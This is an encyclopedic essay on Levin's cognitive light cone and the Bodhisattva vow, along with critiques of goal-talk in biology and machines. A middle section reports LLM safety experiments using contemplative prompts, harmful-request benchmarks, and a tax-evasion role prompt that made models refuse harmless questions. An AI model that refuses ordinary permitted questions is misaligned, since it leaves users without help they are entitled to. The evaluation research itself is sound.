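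The claim is much more plausible if wider care increases intelligence gradually. Someone who decides to become a physician learns medicine through the years of study that follow. Doctor and colleagues describe the vow partly in this way. They argue that people cannot choose their next thought, since they would have to think it first, but can take up practices that gradually change what kinds of thoughts they have. On this reading, wide care leads an agent to meet more varied problems and learn from them.

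The claim that wider care makes an agent more intelligent is about cause and effect, so definitions cannot settle it. A fair test might train two groups of artificial agents with the same computing power, rewarding one group for helping other agents reach their goals and the other for reaching its own, and then give both groups unfamiliar problems. The training problems would have to be equally varied in both groups. Otherwise the caring agents might do better only because they had practised on more kinds of problem, which would help selfish agents just as much.

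Doctor and colleagues go further and hypothesize that revolutionary advances in intelligence, such as superintelligence, *require* care. Sullberg accepts much of their framework and argues that intelligence has to grow with the circle of concern, because larger goals demand more ability to model the world and act on it. But an agent can need an ability without having it, as when a charity worker cares about more people than they can help. Sullberg also concedes that large language models don't fit the pattern, because they became capable without developing care. One could reply that these models do have stress of a kind, since training reduces the gap between a model's predictions and the correct answers. But that gap is the model's own, and reducing it made the models capable without their taking on anyone else's stress. This counts heavily against the claim that intelligence needs wide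 care, though it leaves open whether wide care can help.

### Infinite care and vanishing goals

Doctor and colleagues say that an agent no longer has goals once its Care cone covers every possible state, yet they give a person who has just taken the Bodhisattva vow a Care cone of that size. Taken literally, the two claims mean that this person has no goals and no reason to help anyone.

The conflict arises because the Care cone stands for both the range of things an agent is concerned about and the set of outcomes it would accept. Three beings, each either suffering or not, can together be in 2³ = 8 states. An agent equally content with all eight has no goal, because nothing that happens can count as an error. A vow-taker is also concerned with all three beings, but accepts only the one state in which none of them suffers. With *n* beings, the vow-taker still accepts only one of the 2ⁿ states,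 so the goal becomes more demanding as the vow-taker's concern widens.

Both statements can be true if "covers every state" means *accepts* every state in the first and *is concerned with* every being in the second. The diagram uses one blue region for both meanings, so it cannot show the difference. The chess example has the same problem. Doctor and colleagues say that the Care cone of a perfect player, who sees every possibility in the game, would cover all possible boards. By their own rule, this player should have no goals left, but the player still wants to win.

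A Buddhist might accept that the Bodhisattva has no goals, because there is no self to have them. That answer doesn't fit the account given by Doctor and colleagues. They present dissolving one's goals and enlarging them to help others as alternatives, and they use the name Bodhisattva for the second.

Sullberg offers a more modest reading of the vow, in which it excludes no class of beings in advance but does not require anyone to compute over infinitely many of them. This reading makes the infinite Care cone easy to understand, but infinite care then no longer implies infinite intelligence, because removing a restriction on whose stress counts takes little intelligence.

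### The would-be tyrant and Māra

Doctor and colleagues raise an objection to their own view. If large goals make an agent intelligent, the Bodhisattva should rank beside a tyrant who vows to rule over all other beings, everywhere and for all time, purely for personal enjoyment.

They reply that the tyrant's goals only look vast. Personal needs are limited and rather predictable, because people mostly want the same things, such as pleasure, wealth and health. The tyrant pursues the wishes of one mind, whereas the Bodhisattva takes on the infinitely varied needs of infinitely many beings. They add that the Bodhisattva's path has no end, while the end of a plan to own or destroy everything is easy to imagine.

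This reply changes the measure. The cone was supposed to show how far goals extend in space and time, and on that measure the tyrant and the Bodhisattva tie. Doctor and colleagues break the tie by counting how varied the goals are, which is reasonable to care about but is not what the diagram's axes show. Even on the new measure, the tyrant does better than they allow, because a ruler who wants to control a billion people who would rather be free has to find out what each of them wants, fears and might do to resist. And if human desires are similar and simple enough to make the tyrant's goal dull, then satisfying those desires for every human being is a fairly dull goal too.

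The reply works better against someone who simply wants to destroy everything. The destroyer's goal, an empty universe, is easy to describe and requires no knowledge of the victims' hopes, although achieving it might still take extraordinary skill.

Their other opponent, Māra, is harder to dismiss. In Buddhist scripture, he tried to distract the future Buddha on the eve of his awakening. Doctor and colleagues imagine him making a vow: "Wherever there are beings, let me prevent their awakening!" Māra wants nothing for himself, so they cannot say that personal needs limit his goals. They grant that his cone seems to surpass those of selfish agents. But they suggest that he only wants beings to go on suffering as before, and that keeping things the same takes far less measuring and modifying than transforming them.

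The control engineer's definition of a goal is a reason to doubt this view. By that definition, a thermostat pursues a goal when it holds the temperature steady despite disturbances, and larger disturbances take more work to offset. If Bodhisattvas are trying to free beings everywhere, Māra has to detect and counter every attempt. Similarly, a chess player who only wants a draw still has to foresee threats, and may have to calculate as far ahead as the attacker.

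The reply holds if Māra is a passive obstacle. Doctor and colleagues mention a list of "four māras" drawn from physics and mathematics: entropy, inertia, the limits on proof that Kurt Gödel discovered, and the finite speed of light. These limit everyone without measuring anything. But a passive Māra is not an agent, so there are no longer two intelligences to compare.

Even if the Bodhisattva ranks above Māra, the stronger claim fails, because Māra, a being of pure malice, would still rank far above any ordinary kind person. A third character, who vows only to know everything, raises the same difficulty. Anyone who seriously wanted to know everything would have to build telescopes, run experiments and probably keep an economy going to pay for them, although Doctor and colleagues suspect that this seeker would be too passive because the vow includes no drive to change anything. Large goals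 can serve kindness, cruelty or curiosity, so the size of a cone does not show which of these an agent has. Doctor and colleagues in effect allow for this when they advise engineers to build only beings whose capacity for compassion is both large and outward-facing.

### From the vow to language-model prompts

A follow-up paper, *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023), applies the definitions of stress, care and intelligence to the relationship between people and their machines. "Autopoietic" describes a system that continually produces and maintains itself. The paper uses one model for living, artificial and mixed systems. It recommends treating technology as a partner rather than just a tool.

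The most direct attempt to build on the idea is by Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. They want AI systems to behave well because of how they understand the world, instead of relying on rules imposed from outside. They propose four principles:

- mindfulness, or continuous monitoring of one's own processes
- emptiness, or treating beliefs and goals as provisional
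- non-duality, or seeing no fundamental division between self and others
- boundless care, which they base on Doctor and colleagues' work and define as unconditional care for the flourishing of all beings.

They express boundless care in the mathematics of active inference, a theory in which agents perceive and act so as to reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. The agent minimises this quantity:

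*F* = ∫ *q*(*s*, *w*, *u*) ln [ *q*(*s*, *w*, *u*) / ( *p*(*o* | *s*, *w*, *γ*) *p*(*s*, *w* | *u*) *p*(*u*) ) ] d*s* d*w* d*u*

Here *s* is the agent's own state, *w* is the well-being of others, *u* is a course of action and *o* is what the agent observes. The function *q* is the agent's current estimate of *s*, *w* and *u*, and *p* is its model of how all four are related. The term *γ* sets how much the agent trusts evidence about others' well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues would set it high for signs of distress, so that other beings' suffering strongly affects what the agent predicts and does. But a high *γ* only makes the agent track distress closely, which a skilled torturer also does. The wish to reduce distress has to come from the preferences built into *p*.

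Their experiment was much simpler than this formula. Laukkonen and colleagues took 100 harmful or risky requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and gave each to OpenAI's model GPT-4o in seven ways. One was the plain request, and the other six added instructions based on one of the four principles, on all four together, or on "prior relaxation", a version of emptiness in which the model first wrote down its possible biases. The boundless-care prompt included an instruction to regard "every being's suffering as your own signal of misalignment", which is close to the idea of turning sensors outwards. GPT-4o also scored the answers out of 100.

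| Instructions | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None (standard) | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

Every gain over the standard prompt was statistically significant except the one for emptiness. The combined prompt scored 15.3 points higher than the standard prompt, a large difference of nearly one standard deviation. But boundless care beat non-duality by only 0.4 points, while scores within each condition typically varied by about 15, so the results do not show that care works better than non-duality.

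The scoring also favoured the contemplative prompts. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40 per cent of each score, and the combined prompt asked for compassion. A rise of 38 points on those three criteria would produce the whole 15-point gain without making any answer less harmful. In one published example, a student asks for help cheating in a test. With the standard prompt, the model declines in a single sentence. With the boundless-care prompt, it also declines, but expresses sympathy and suggests talking to the teacher. The second answer is kinder and probably more useful, though no safer. In another example, the contemplative answer is safer because it leaves out the standard answer's advice on attacking a person's moral character. Laukkonen and colleagues did not test a prompt that only told the model to be careful, so their experiment cannot show whether the Buddhist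 content mattered.

Two members of that team took part in a stronger test. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave a 171-word prompt containing all four principles to eight newer models from six companies. They tested the models on 300 dangerous requests from SOSBench, a benchmark covering six scientific fields, and had a different model, GPT-4o-mini, label each answer only as safe or unsafe, with no credit for empathy. They also used 250 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), to check whether the prompt only made models refuse more often.

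Three of the models already gave safe answers more than 90 per cent of the time. Without any prompt, the other five did so 36 to 72 per cent of the time, and the contemplative prompt raised that share sharply on average while adding few refusals of harmless questions. Telling models to act as an accountant who helps clients evade taxes also produced many more safe answers, but the second benchmark showed that this was largely because the models began refusing harmless questions too.

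This is better evidence that the contemplative prompt improves safety, though it comes from few models. One of the five went out of service before the researchers could give it the harmless questions, so only four have both results. The prompt again combined all four principles, so the contribution of care is unknown. A related experiment suggests that contemplative content may not be necessary. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of the model DeepSeek V4 Flash hold a long conversation that began with an arithmetic problem, the model became more resistant to harmful requests afterwards.

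Both experiments measured how safely models answer, but Doctor and colleagues' central claim is that care makes an agent more intelligent. A test of that claim would compare how many hard problems models solve with and without the prompt. Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues (2026), a separate group at Purdue University and Washington University in St. Louis, are building software that could make such comparisons easier. Their paper, *Toward Contemplative LLM*, describes a system for trying any combination of models, benchmarks and scoring methods, starting with mental health. The module for contemplative prompts is still under development and has no results yet.

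## The views that reject goals in cells or in machines

A diagram that compares a bacterium, a thermostat and a person by the size of their goals assumes that all three have goals. Some of Levin's critics deny that the bacterium does. They hold that feedback mechanisms and natural selection already explain what cells do, so talk of goals adds nothing. Others accept that the bacterium has goals but deny that the thermostat does, because they think only a living thing, which has to keep making itself, can have goals of its own.

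### Mechanism and natural selection

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, call agency in biology "a concept without a research program". They argue mainly against the idea that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determined activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They distinguish goals that someone has in mind from adaptations that people also call goals. A person can have even an invented goal in mind, such as winning at football. A yeast cell can't have a goal in mind, and what looks like its goal is a trait that spread because earlier cells that had it left more offspring. Mechanisms explain how the trait works and selection explains why the cell has it, so there is nothing left for "agency" to explain.

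Some critics think goals are misleading even as a guide to what is good for an animal. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, damage their livers and die soon afterwards. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. The behaviour looks self-destructive, and only counting offspring can show whether it is adaptive.

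Another problem is how to find out what a cell's goal is. If a stem cell turns into a muscle cell, someone could say that was its goal, and if it dies instead, they could say its goal was death. Explaining the outcome by the goal is circular unless something other than the outcome reveals the goal. DiFrisco and Gawne also reject persistence and plasticity, the two features that Levin and Resnik require of intelligence. Every animal heads persistently towards death from any starting point, but biologists learn nothing by calling death its goal.

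Death does not count as a goal under the control engineer's definition. Animals spend energy to delay it, and if a doctor postpones a patient's death, the patient's body does not work to bring it forward again.

A harder objection is that several goals can fit the same behaviour. On an ordinary day, a thermostat with the goal of keeping the room at 21 °C behaves exactly like one with the goal of keeping its own sensor at 21 °C. Experiments can rule out some rival goals. If an ice pack is held against the sensor, the heater runs until the room is far too hot, which suggests that the goal concerns the sensor. But this result also shrinks the goal from a whole room to a piece of metal a few millimetres across. A bacterium's goal might likewise be a certain reading on its sensors, more sugar, staying alive or leaving descendants, and these differ enormously in size. Because the cone measures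 the reach of a goal, this ambiguity is a more serious problem for the cone than for the word "goal".

DiFrisco and Gawne also offer a rival account of one of Levin's examples, the bacterium that switches to a different sugar instead of swimming toward more of the first. *Escherichia coli* has a cluster of genes, the *lac* operon, for digesting lactose. Two regulatory proteins respond to the levels of lactose and glucose, and the genes switch on when lactose is present and glucose is low. The cell has two stable states, and its chemistry and surroundings determine which one it is in. Some chemical mixtures and heated liquids also switch between stable patterns. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that if the bacterium's switch counts as a choice, it is hard to see why a heated liquid's switch would not.

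Critics who reject goals in cells also explain how a whole affects its parts without treating the whole as an agent. The voltage across a neuron's membrane opens and closes its ion channels, and the channels in turn change the voltage. The voltage belongs to the whole cell and each channel is a single protein, so the influence runs in both directions between levels. Biologists worked this out by ordinary experiments, and the critics argue that calling the voltage an agent would add nothing. This is awkward for Levin's account, which relies on both voltages and the influence of larger selves on their parts.

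Critics use birds to argue against the idea that simple organisms must have a little of whatever humans have a lot of. Flight evolved gradually, but the wingless dinosaurs from which birds descend could not fly even a little. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from evolution alone that bacteria have minds. It is weaker against the claim that bacteria have small goals, because bacteria already correct errors, whereas those dinosaurs did not fly at all.

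Another reason for caution is that people see purposes so readily that an impression of purpose is weak evidence of a real one. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a cartoon of two triangles and a circle moving about, and most viewers described the shapes as chasing or helping one another. DiFrisco, in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), warns that importing a psychological concept into biology risks crediting all life with a hidden self-awareness.

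In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees with DiFrisco and Gawne that anyone who puts agency beyond the reach of mechanism and selection needs strong proof, but he thinks they criticize a broad range of views. As Levin defines them, goals are feedback loops made of physical parts, and natural selection may well have put those parts in place. The remaining dispute is over whether calling this arrangement a goal helps anyone discover anything.

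### Adams and the demand for concepts

The philosopher Fred Adams objected in 2018 to researchers who attribute cognition to bacteria and plants. Sims explains in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that Adams holds that cognition requires states with conceptual content. Such states mean something about the world and so can be true or false.

Adams gives the example of a person in a warming room. She senses the rising average energy of the air molecules, whether or not she knows it, because that is what the warmth is. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Unlike the information from her senses alone, her thought presents the change in one particular way. Adams holds that a bacterium has only sensory information and fixed ways of responding to it. He doesn't mind if biologists loosely call this "cognition", but thinks it does harm if they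 mean it literally.

The cone is open to this objection because its definition includes the word "represent". If representing a goal requires concepts, a bacterium has no cone, and it is doubtful that even a dog has one. Levin requires much less, since a thermostat represents its set point only in the sense that it compares the room's temperature with it. Adams can consistently accept that this comparison takes place and refuse to call it cognition.

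Sims replies that cognitive scientists study a great deal that needs no concepts. For example, a baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it stays steady in his field of view, without working out where it will land. Adams could answer that such research isn't really about cognition, but he would need a reason other than his own criterion to avoid arguing in a circle.

Sims proposes that the "aboutness" of mental states comes in degrees, with no sharp boundary, and measures it by how far into the future a state can guide behaviour. A state that guides behaviour over minutes is more complex than one that does so over seconds. He cites Levin's 2019 paper in support, and his scale closely resembles the cone's time axis, although it grades anticipation rather than the size of goals. Sims also ties the simplest kind of content to the conditions a living thing must stay within to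 survive, so his scale includes bacteria but not thermostats.

### A thermos, a pigeon and a fever

Levin answers such critics with the central test of TAME, his 2022 framework, which is to keep whichever description gives the best prediction and control for the least effort. Attributing a goal to a system can fail this test as well as pass it.

A thermos keeps coffee hot and lemonade cold because its insulation slows the flow of heat in both directions. This explains everything the thermos does, including its eventual failure, when both drinks reach room temperature. Supposing that the thermos also knows which drink is inside and what its owner wants improves no prediction and gives the owner no new way to control it.

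By contrast, a trainer can teach a pigeon to peck a disc by rewarding it with grain, without knowing anything about its neurons. Someone who tried to produce the same pecking by setting the activity of each neuron would need far more information and would probably fail. Describing the pigeon as wanting grain is therefore useful, even though its neurons produce the pecking.

Human fever shows that a goal can be just as useful for explaining processes that nobody consciously directs. Suppose an infection raises the body's set point from 37 °C to 39 °C. At 38 °C the patient is warmer than usual but shivers, because the body is still below its new set point. If a drug then lowers the set point back to 37 °C, the same patient sweats. A physician who knew only the patient's temperature could not reliably predict either response. Physiologists can also name the molecules that raise the set point,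 so the goal and the mechanism are part of the same explanation.

Levin wants to do the same for body shape. He says his approach led to experiments on flatworms in which briefly disturbing the electrical signals between cells made fragments regrow with two heads. Pieces cut from those worms also regrew with two heads, without further treatment. He thinks the disturbance rewrote a stored target shape.

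DiFrisco and Gawne answer that changing one variable and watching for an effect on another is what they mean by mechanistic research. They also point out that a goal of healing does not predict when wounds will fail to heal, as happens when tumours form. And an idea can lead to a good experiment without being true. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream of a snake biting its own tail suggested the ring structure of benzene to him. Better evidence for a goal would be a surprising prediction that follows from the goal and not from the mechanisms already known. Fever provides an example, and the experiments on cells have to meet the same standard.

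### Useful goals and real ones

Even if assigning a goal to a system predicts its behavior perfectly, that might not show that the system really has the goal. Levin thinks there is no further fact about whether it does. Bourrat and Barron disagree, because talk of goals is often useful for things that are unlikely to have them. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood avoids a long account of fluid flow, muscle and nerves, and evolutionary biologists make good predictions by treating a gene as if it were trying to multiply. This shorthand can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her.

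Bourrat and Barron therefore propose a thought experiment as a separate test. They imagine taking something out of its place and putting it back at random in its normal surroundings, then ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce.

| What is moved | What would happen | Candidate for having goals? |
|---|---|---|
| A human gene | The cell generally copies it only if it is back in a suitable position in the DNA | No |
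| An autonomous retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that codes for the proteins that copy it | It can persist and copy itself within the cell | Yes |
| A free-living cell | It survives and divides | Yes |
| A piece of tissue or an organ | It usually dies unless it is connected to a blood supply | Usually not |
| An animal, plant or fungus | It usually lives on and reproduces | Yes |
| A honey-bee colony | It prospers, as beekeepers who move hives know | Yes |

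Something that passes the test is only a candidate for having goals, because Bourrat and Barron leave open what else a goal requires. The tissue that regrows a salamander's leg fails the test because it could not usually live alone, so on their view the goal of a complete leg belongs to the salamander. Attributing that goal to the tissue would be what they call a "metonymic fallacy", which means giving a part a property that belongs only to the whole. Levin's diagram would then have nothing between single cells and whole animals.

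The test is a rough guide, as its proponents acknowledge, and it sorts things by independence rather than by what they pursue. A patient on a ventilator cannot survive without it but may still be planning next year's holiday. A retrotransposon passes the test, although copying itself need not involve comparing anything with a set point. So whether something can survive alone does not establish whether it has a goal.

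A more direct method is to look for a feedback loop. Researchers try to find what measures the present state, what stores the standard and what acts on the difference. If they can also change the standard and see the system work towards the new one, they have better grounds for attributing a goal to it than convenience. Fever meets this requirement, but the heart does not meet it merely because it is handy to describe it as a pump. The method also attributes a goal to a thermostat, since it does not require the loop to be alive.

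### Jaeger's case for goals of one's own

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, thinks it is a mistake to attribute goals to a thermostat. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that bacteria set and pursue their own goals, while people always supply the goals of algorithms. He writes about AI rather than Levin's cone, but his argument applies to any machine that somebody built for a purpose.

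It rests on what a cell has to do to stay in existence:

1. Its metabolism makes the building materials, including fats and the long chains that will become proteins.
2. The chains fold into working proteins, but only if conditions inside the cell, such as acidity and salt levels, are right.
3. The membrane and the pumps in it maintain those conditions. Both are products of the first two steps, and the first step needs working proteins to run.

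Each process in a cell depends on the others, so the cell produces everything that keeps its processes going, although it must take in food and energy. Jaeger calls this organisational closure. A candle flame also uses up energy and keeps its form for a while, but it doesn't build the structures that channel the energy. A cell must build them or die, so staying alive is its primary goal, and one that nobody gave it. A bacterium that swims towards food is serving this goal, and needs no thoughts or intentions.

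An algorithm, in contrast, works on somebody's behalf. Engineers provide its objective, its data and the hardware it runs on. Anyone can store it, erase it and load it again years later without affecting its performance, and it does nothing to keep itself in existence. Jaeger thinks that more data or computing power would not make it an agent, because agency depends on how a system is organised and not on its size.

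In *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk he gave in February 2026, Jaeger challenges a famous thought experiment in which surgeons replace the neurons in someone's brain, one at a time, with devices that do the same job. If the person's mind survives every replacement, it seems that minds do not depend on living cells. The story resembles the ship of Theseus, whose rotten planks the Athenians replaced until none of the originals remained. Jaeger replies that "cells are not planks". A plank has one known job, while what a neuron does keeps changing and depends on its history, its neighbours and the chemicals around it. Nobody can list everything a neuron might do, so nobody can be sure that a device does the same.

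Two of the arguments in this essay are problems for the cone. Jaeger argues that organisational closure is different from feedback, because feedback only regulates existing processes (a thermostat does not build its own sensor), while a cell's processes bring one another into existence. If he is right, Levin has taken his idea of a goal from the wrong kind of system. Jaeger also argues that no model can predict all the future states of a living thing, even in principle. But a cone is meant to show the largest goal an agent *can* pursue. If nobody can know everything a cell might do, a biologist can only draw the largest goal that cells of its kind have shown so far.

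Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein, cancer researchers who work at Tufts, as Levin does, defend the agency of organisms. They object when biologists borrow words such as "program" from computing, because these words make cells and organisms look like passive recipients of instructions. In their account, cells multiply and move by default, whereas machines have no such activity of their own. Biologists therefore need to explain why most cells in a body don't multiply or move. Levin agrees that cells are active, but he describes them in the language of hardware and software that Soto and Sonnenschein want biology to give up.

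Jaeger attacked Levin in a 2024 blog post, *Why TAME is lame*. According to the philosopher Matthew Segall in Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin’s New Paradigm Biology* (2024), the post accuses Levin of exaggerating the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution, and of building a particular metaphysics into his experimental work. Segall shares some of Jaeger's worries but rejects the personal attacks, and thinks the laboratory's results so far justify more testing. Experiments can test how much bioelectric fields matter, but Levin could be wrong about that and still be right that machines have goals, or vice versa.

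DiFrisco and Gawne are not persuaded by Jaeger's kind of agency. They accept the description of a cell as maintaining itself, but they think that description explains the cell's behaviour without the word "agent".

### Levin's case against a dividing line

Levin answers that "machine" and "organism" are ways of dealing with a thing, and that both can suit the same body. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he advises against hiring an orthopaedic surgeon who doesn't regard the body as a mechanical machine, or a psychotherapist who does. Even the surgeon needs both views. Screws and plates hold a broken bone in place, but the operation succeeds only because the bone, unlike a table, then heals itself.

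He also has a clever response to Jaeger. He agrees that formal models don't capture everything organisms can do, but claims that they don't capture everything computers and materials can do either.

Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, add that the debate has focused on features of older machines that are not essential to machines in general. Levin also argues from development, in a conversation with Segall reported by Footnotes2Plato. Everyone was once an egg cell, "a little blob of chemistry", and gradually became a thinking adult. A biologist can watch the whole process in a frog without finding a moment when chemistry stops and mind begins.

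The argument from development does not count against Jaeger's view, because an egg is already a living cell that maintains itself, so development never crosses the line he draws at self-manufacture. The origin of life is a better test. Jaeger admits that it would be astronomically improbable for all of a cell's processes to have started together, and says that researchers must look for a more plausible path in steps. Some of those steps may have involved systems that only partly made themselves, in which case self-manufacture comes in degrees. That would blur his line, but systems that fully make themselves would still differ from those that don't make themselves at all.

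Levin's imagined mixtures of person and robot are also less of a problem for Jaeger than they first appear. Jaeger allows that life might exist with a very different chemistry, so he asks whether a system makes itself, not whether it is made of flesh. Someone with an artificial leg still makes and maintains the rest of their body. In a robot with a few human brain cells, the cells maintain themselves but the robot doesn't. Some mixtures would be hard to classify, but Jaeger has a principled way to approach them, so Levin is too quick to conclude that no convincing line exists.

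Jaeger also overlooks a possibility in one of his arguments against self-building machines. If software controlled a factory that made its computers, he asks, what would make the factory's own machines? He concludes that the chain can end only with somebody outside the system. But it could also form a circle if the machines could make one another, which is how he says a cell avoids the problem. A cell doesn't start from nothing either, since it gets its first membrane and proteins from a parent cell. Jaeger also argues that today's computers keep hardware and software strictly apart, and that nobody is close to building one that doesn't. That is a serious limit on present technology, but it doesn't show that an artificial system could never make itself.

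Whether a system pursues a goal is a separate question from where the goal came from. A guide dog follows a route that its owner chose, and still finds a way around roadworks. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called a target-seeking torpedo purposeful although engineers had given it its purpose. A thermostat can have a very small cone without having any goal of its own in Jaeger's sense. It has no stake in the outcome, because nothing happens to it if the room stays cold, whereas a bacterium that finds no food eventually dies. This difference may matter when people ask what they owe to a machine, but it doesn't change the reach of the machine's goals.

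### *Ingressing Minds* and the source of goals

Levin has recently begun to ask where goals come from, as well as which systems have them. *Ingressing Minds* (2026) proposes that some of the patterns found in bodies and minds belong to a "Platonic space", much as mathematical truths hold whether or not anyone has discovered them. Evolution and engineers would then build things through which such patterns can appear, and the patterns would not be exclusive to living bodies or to machines.

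Levin gave an example in the conversation reported by Footnotes2Plato. Suppose that evolution favours a particular triangle. Once evolution has found two of the angles, it doesn't need to search for the third, because the angles of a triangle always add up to 180°.

Readers disagree about the idea. Segall, who had welcomed this line of thought before the paper appeared, compares it with the philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead, who tried to combine Plato's forms with evolution. Nathan Sweet, commenting on Segall's essay, accepts the geometry but sees no reason to infer a realm of forms that influences living things. He imagines an engineer who says that her algorithm finds bridges by searching a space of eternal ones, and argues that her claim adds nothing unless it changes a prediction about which bridges she will find, or when. Levin can hardly dismiss this demand, because it is very close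 to TAME's own test. Sweet also worries that supporters of intelligent design will borrow any talk of non-physical influences.

The size of a cognitive light cone does not depend on where the goal comes from. If a salamander's cells do work towards a complete leg, their goal spans the length of the leg, whether the leg's pattern comes from genes, physics or a Platonic space.

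## Whether the size of an agent's goals can be measured

Levin offered his "semi-quantitative" diagram as the beginning of a measure. In 2019 he called finding out an agent's goals "non-trivial empirical work" and said the scheme needed much more development before people studying animals or AI could apply it directly. He expected experiments to reveal each system's set points and the distances and times over which it measures and acts to maintain them. He did not describe such an experiment, and without one, biologists who draw different outlines for the same dog cannot settle which is right.

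### Disturb something and see whether the agent corrects it

The control engineer's definition of a goal suggests a method, which is to create disturbances and watch where the agent spends energy to correct them. As an illustration, a test might run like this:

1. Pick a state of the world at distance *d* from the agent, and arrange for it to go wrong after a delay *t* unless the agent acts now.
2. Record whether the agent spends effort to prevent this.
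3. Repeat many times, and run control trials in which nothing is about to go wrong.
4. Mark the point (*d*, *t*) on a map if the agent acts clearly more often than in the control trials.

The outline around the marked points is the upper half of the agent's cone.

For example, a simulated agent that waters plants might stand at one end of a row of 50 pots, with a moisture reading from each. Its program counts a loss of 1 if any of the nearest three pots dries out and ignores the other 47. It discounts later losses, so a loss *t* steps away counts as 0.9ᵗ. Watering any pot counts as a loss of 0.2. If the readings show that one of the nearest three pots will dry out in *t* steps, and the agent can only prevent this by watering now, watering is worthwhile when 0.9ᵗ is more than 0.2. This is true up to 15 steps ahead (0.206) but not at 16 (0.185).

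Real agents are less consistent, so suppose that this one does the opposite of what it has calculated 10 per cent of the time. In 100 control trials it will water about 10 times for no reason. Chance alone would very rarely produce 20, so the researcher marks any point where the agent waters at least 20 times in 100. The expected results are:

| Distance of the threatened pot | 5 steps ahead | 15 steps ahead | 16 steps ahead | 30 steps ahead |
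|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pot away | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 pots away | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 pots away | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 pots away | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The outline is a rectangle three pots wide and 15 steps high. A researcher who had never seen the program would get the width right, even though the agent can sense all 50 pots. This is encouraging because Levin's 2022 definition requires the size of an agent's goals to be separate from how far it can sense.

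The height is less satisfactory because it depends on the penalty for making a correction. If the penalty for watering is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same agent with the same program acts up to 37 steps ahead. Researchers could fix the penalty for one kind of agent, but it is hard to say what penalty for a bacterium would equal a given penalty for a dog.

An unmarked point can also mean that the agent lacks the ability to act. If the hose reached only two pots, the third would look as if it lay outside the agent's goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal pursuit. The researchers gave language models tasks with building blocks, and separately measured how well each model could do the parts of a task, such as thinking of possible arrangements and evaluating them. From these results they simulated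 a baseline score and the score a model would get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose the baseline is 20, the full-ability score is 100, and the model scores 60. The model has covered half the distance from 20 to 100, and lack of ability does not explain the rest. The equivalent for the plant-waterer would be to check whether it can wet the third pot at all.

That correction cannot help with outcomes the agent cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves just like one that is wandering. They also imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. Levin includes distress about the eventual death of the Sun in the human cone, but nobody can prevent it, so a disturbance test would not detect that concern. People can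 report such concerns, but animals and cells cannot, so for them the test can show only goals that they have some means of pursuing.

Some experiments of this general kind have been done on simulated creatures. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) tests whether a disturbance makes creatures change direction in Lenia, a computer simulation in which lifelike shapes glide across a grid. It covered four creatures in ten environments, with one type of disturbance at one spatial scale, so it doesn't map how far the creatures' goals reach. The paper also discusses Francis Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it returns to its usual state after being disturbed, but leaves open whether this could provide a general measure. Such a measure would show how robust a goal is, not how large it is. A thermostat with a powerful heater can recover from a colder night than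 one with a weak heater, but both have the same goal of keeping a room at 21 °C.

### The horizon of an agent that discounts the future

The plant-waterer's factor of 0.9 is a standard feature of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The quantity it maximises, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, is

*G* = *R*₁ + *γR*₂ + *γ*²*R*₃ + …

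where *R*₁ is the next reward, *R*₂ the one after it, and so on, and *γ* is the discount factor, here between 0 and 1. An agent with *γ* near 0 is short-sighted, while one with *γ* near 1 gives later rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones.

The weights add up to 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*), which engineers often use as the agent's effective horizon. It is 10 steps when *γ* is 0.9 and 100 steps when *γ* is 0.99. An agent with *γ* = 0.9 values one unit of reward at every step forever as much as ten units now. The effective horizon looks like a measure of the cone's height, and calculating it for a machine requires no experiment because *γ* is in the program.

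But the horizon is not a sharp limit. With *γ* = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step, and the plant-waterer acts 15 or 37 steps ahead depending on the price. The length of a step also varies between agents. A hundred steps last ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, and more than three months for a program that places one order a day. Finally, the discount factor measures how much the future counts, not what the agent wants in it, so a controller with a horizon of 100 years might care only about the temperature of its own sensor.

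The formula fits people less well than machines. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, probably describes human behaviour better. A simple hyperbolic rule gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the same method would give everyone who discounts this way an infinite horizon.

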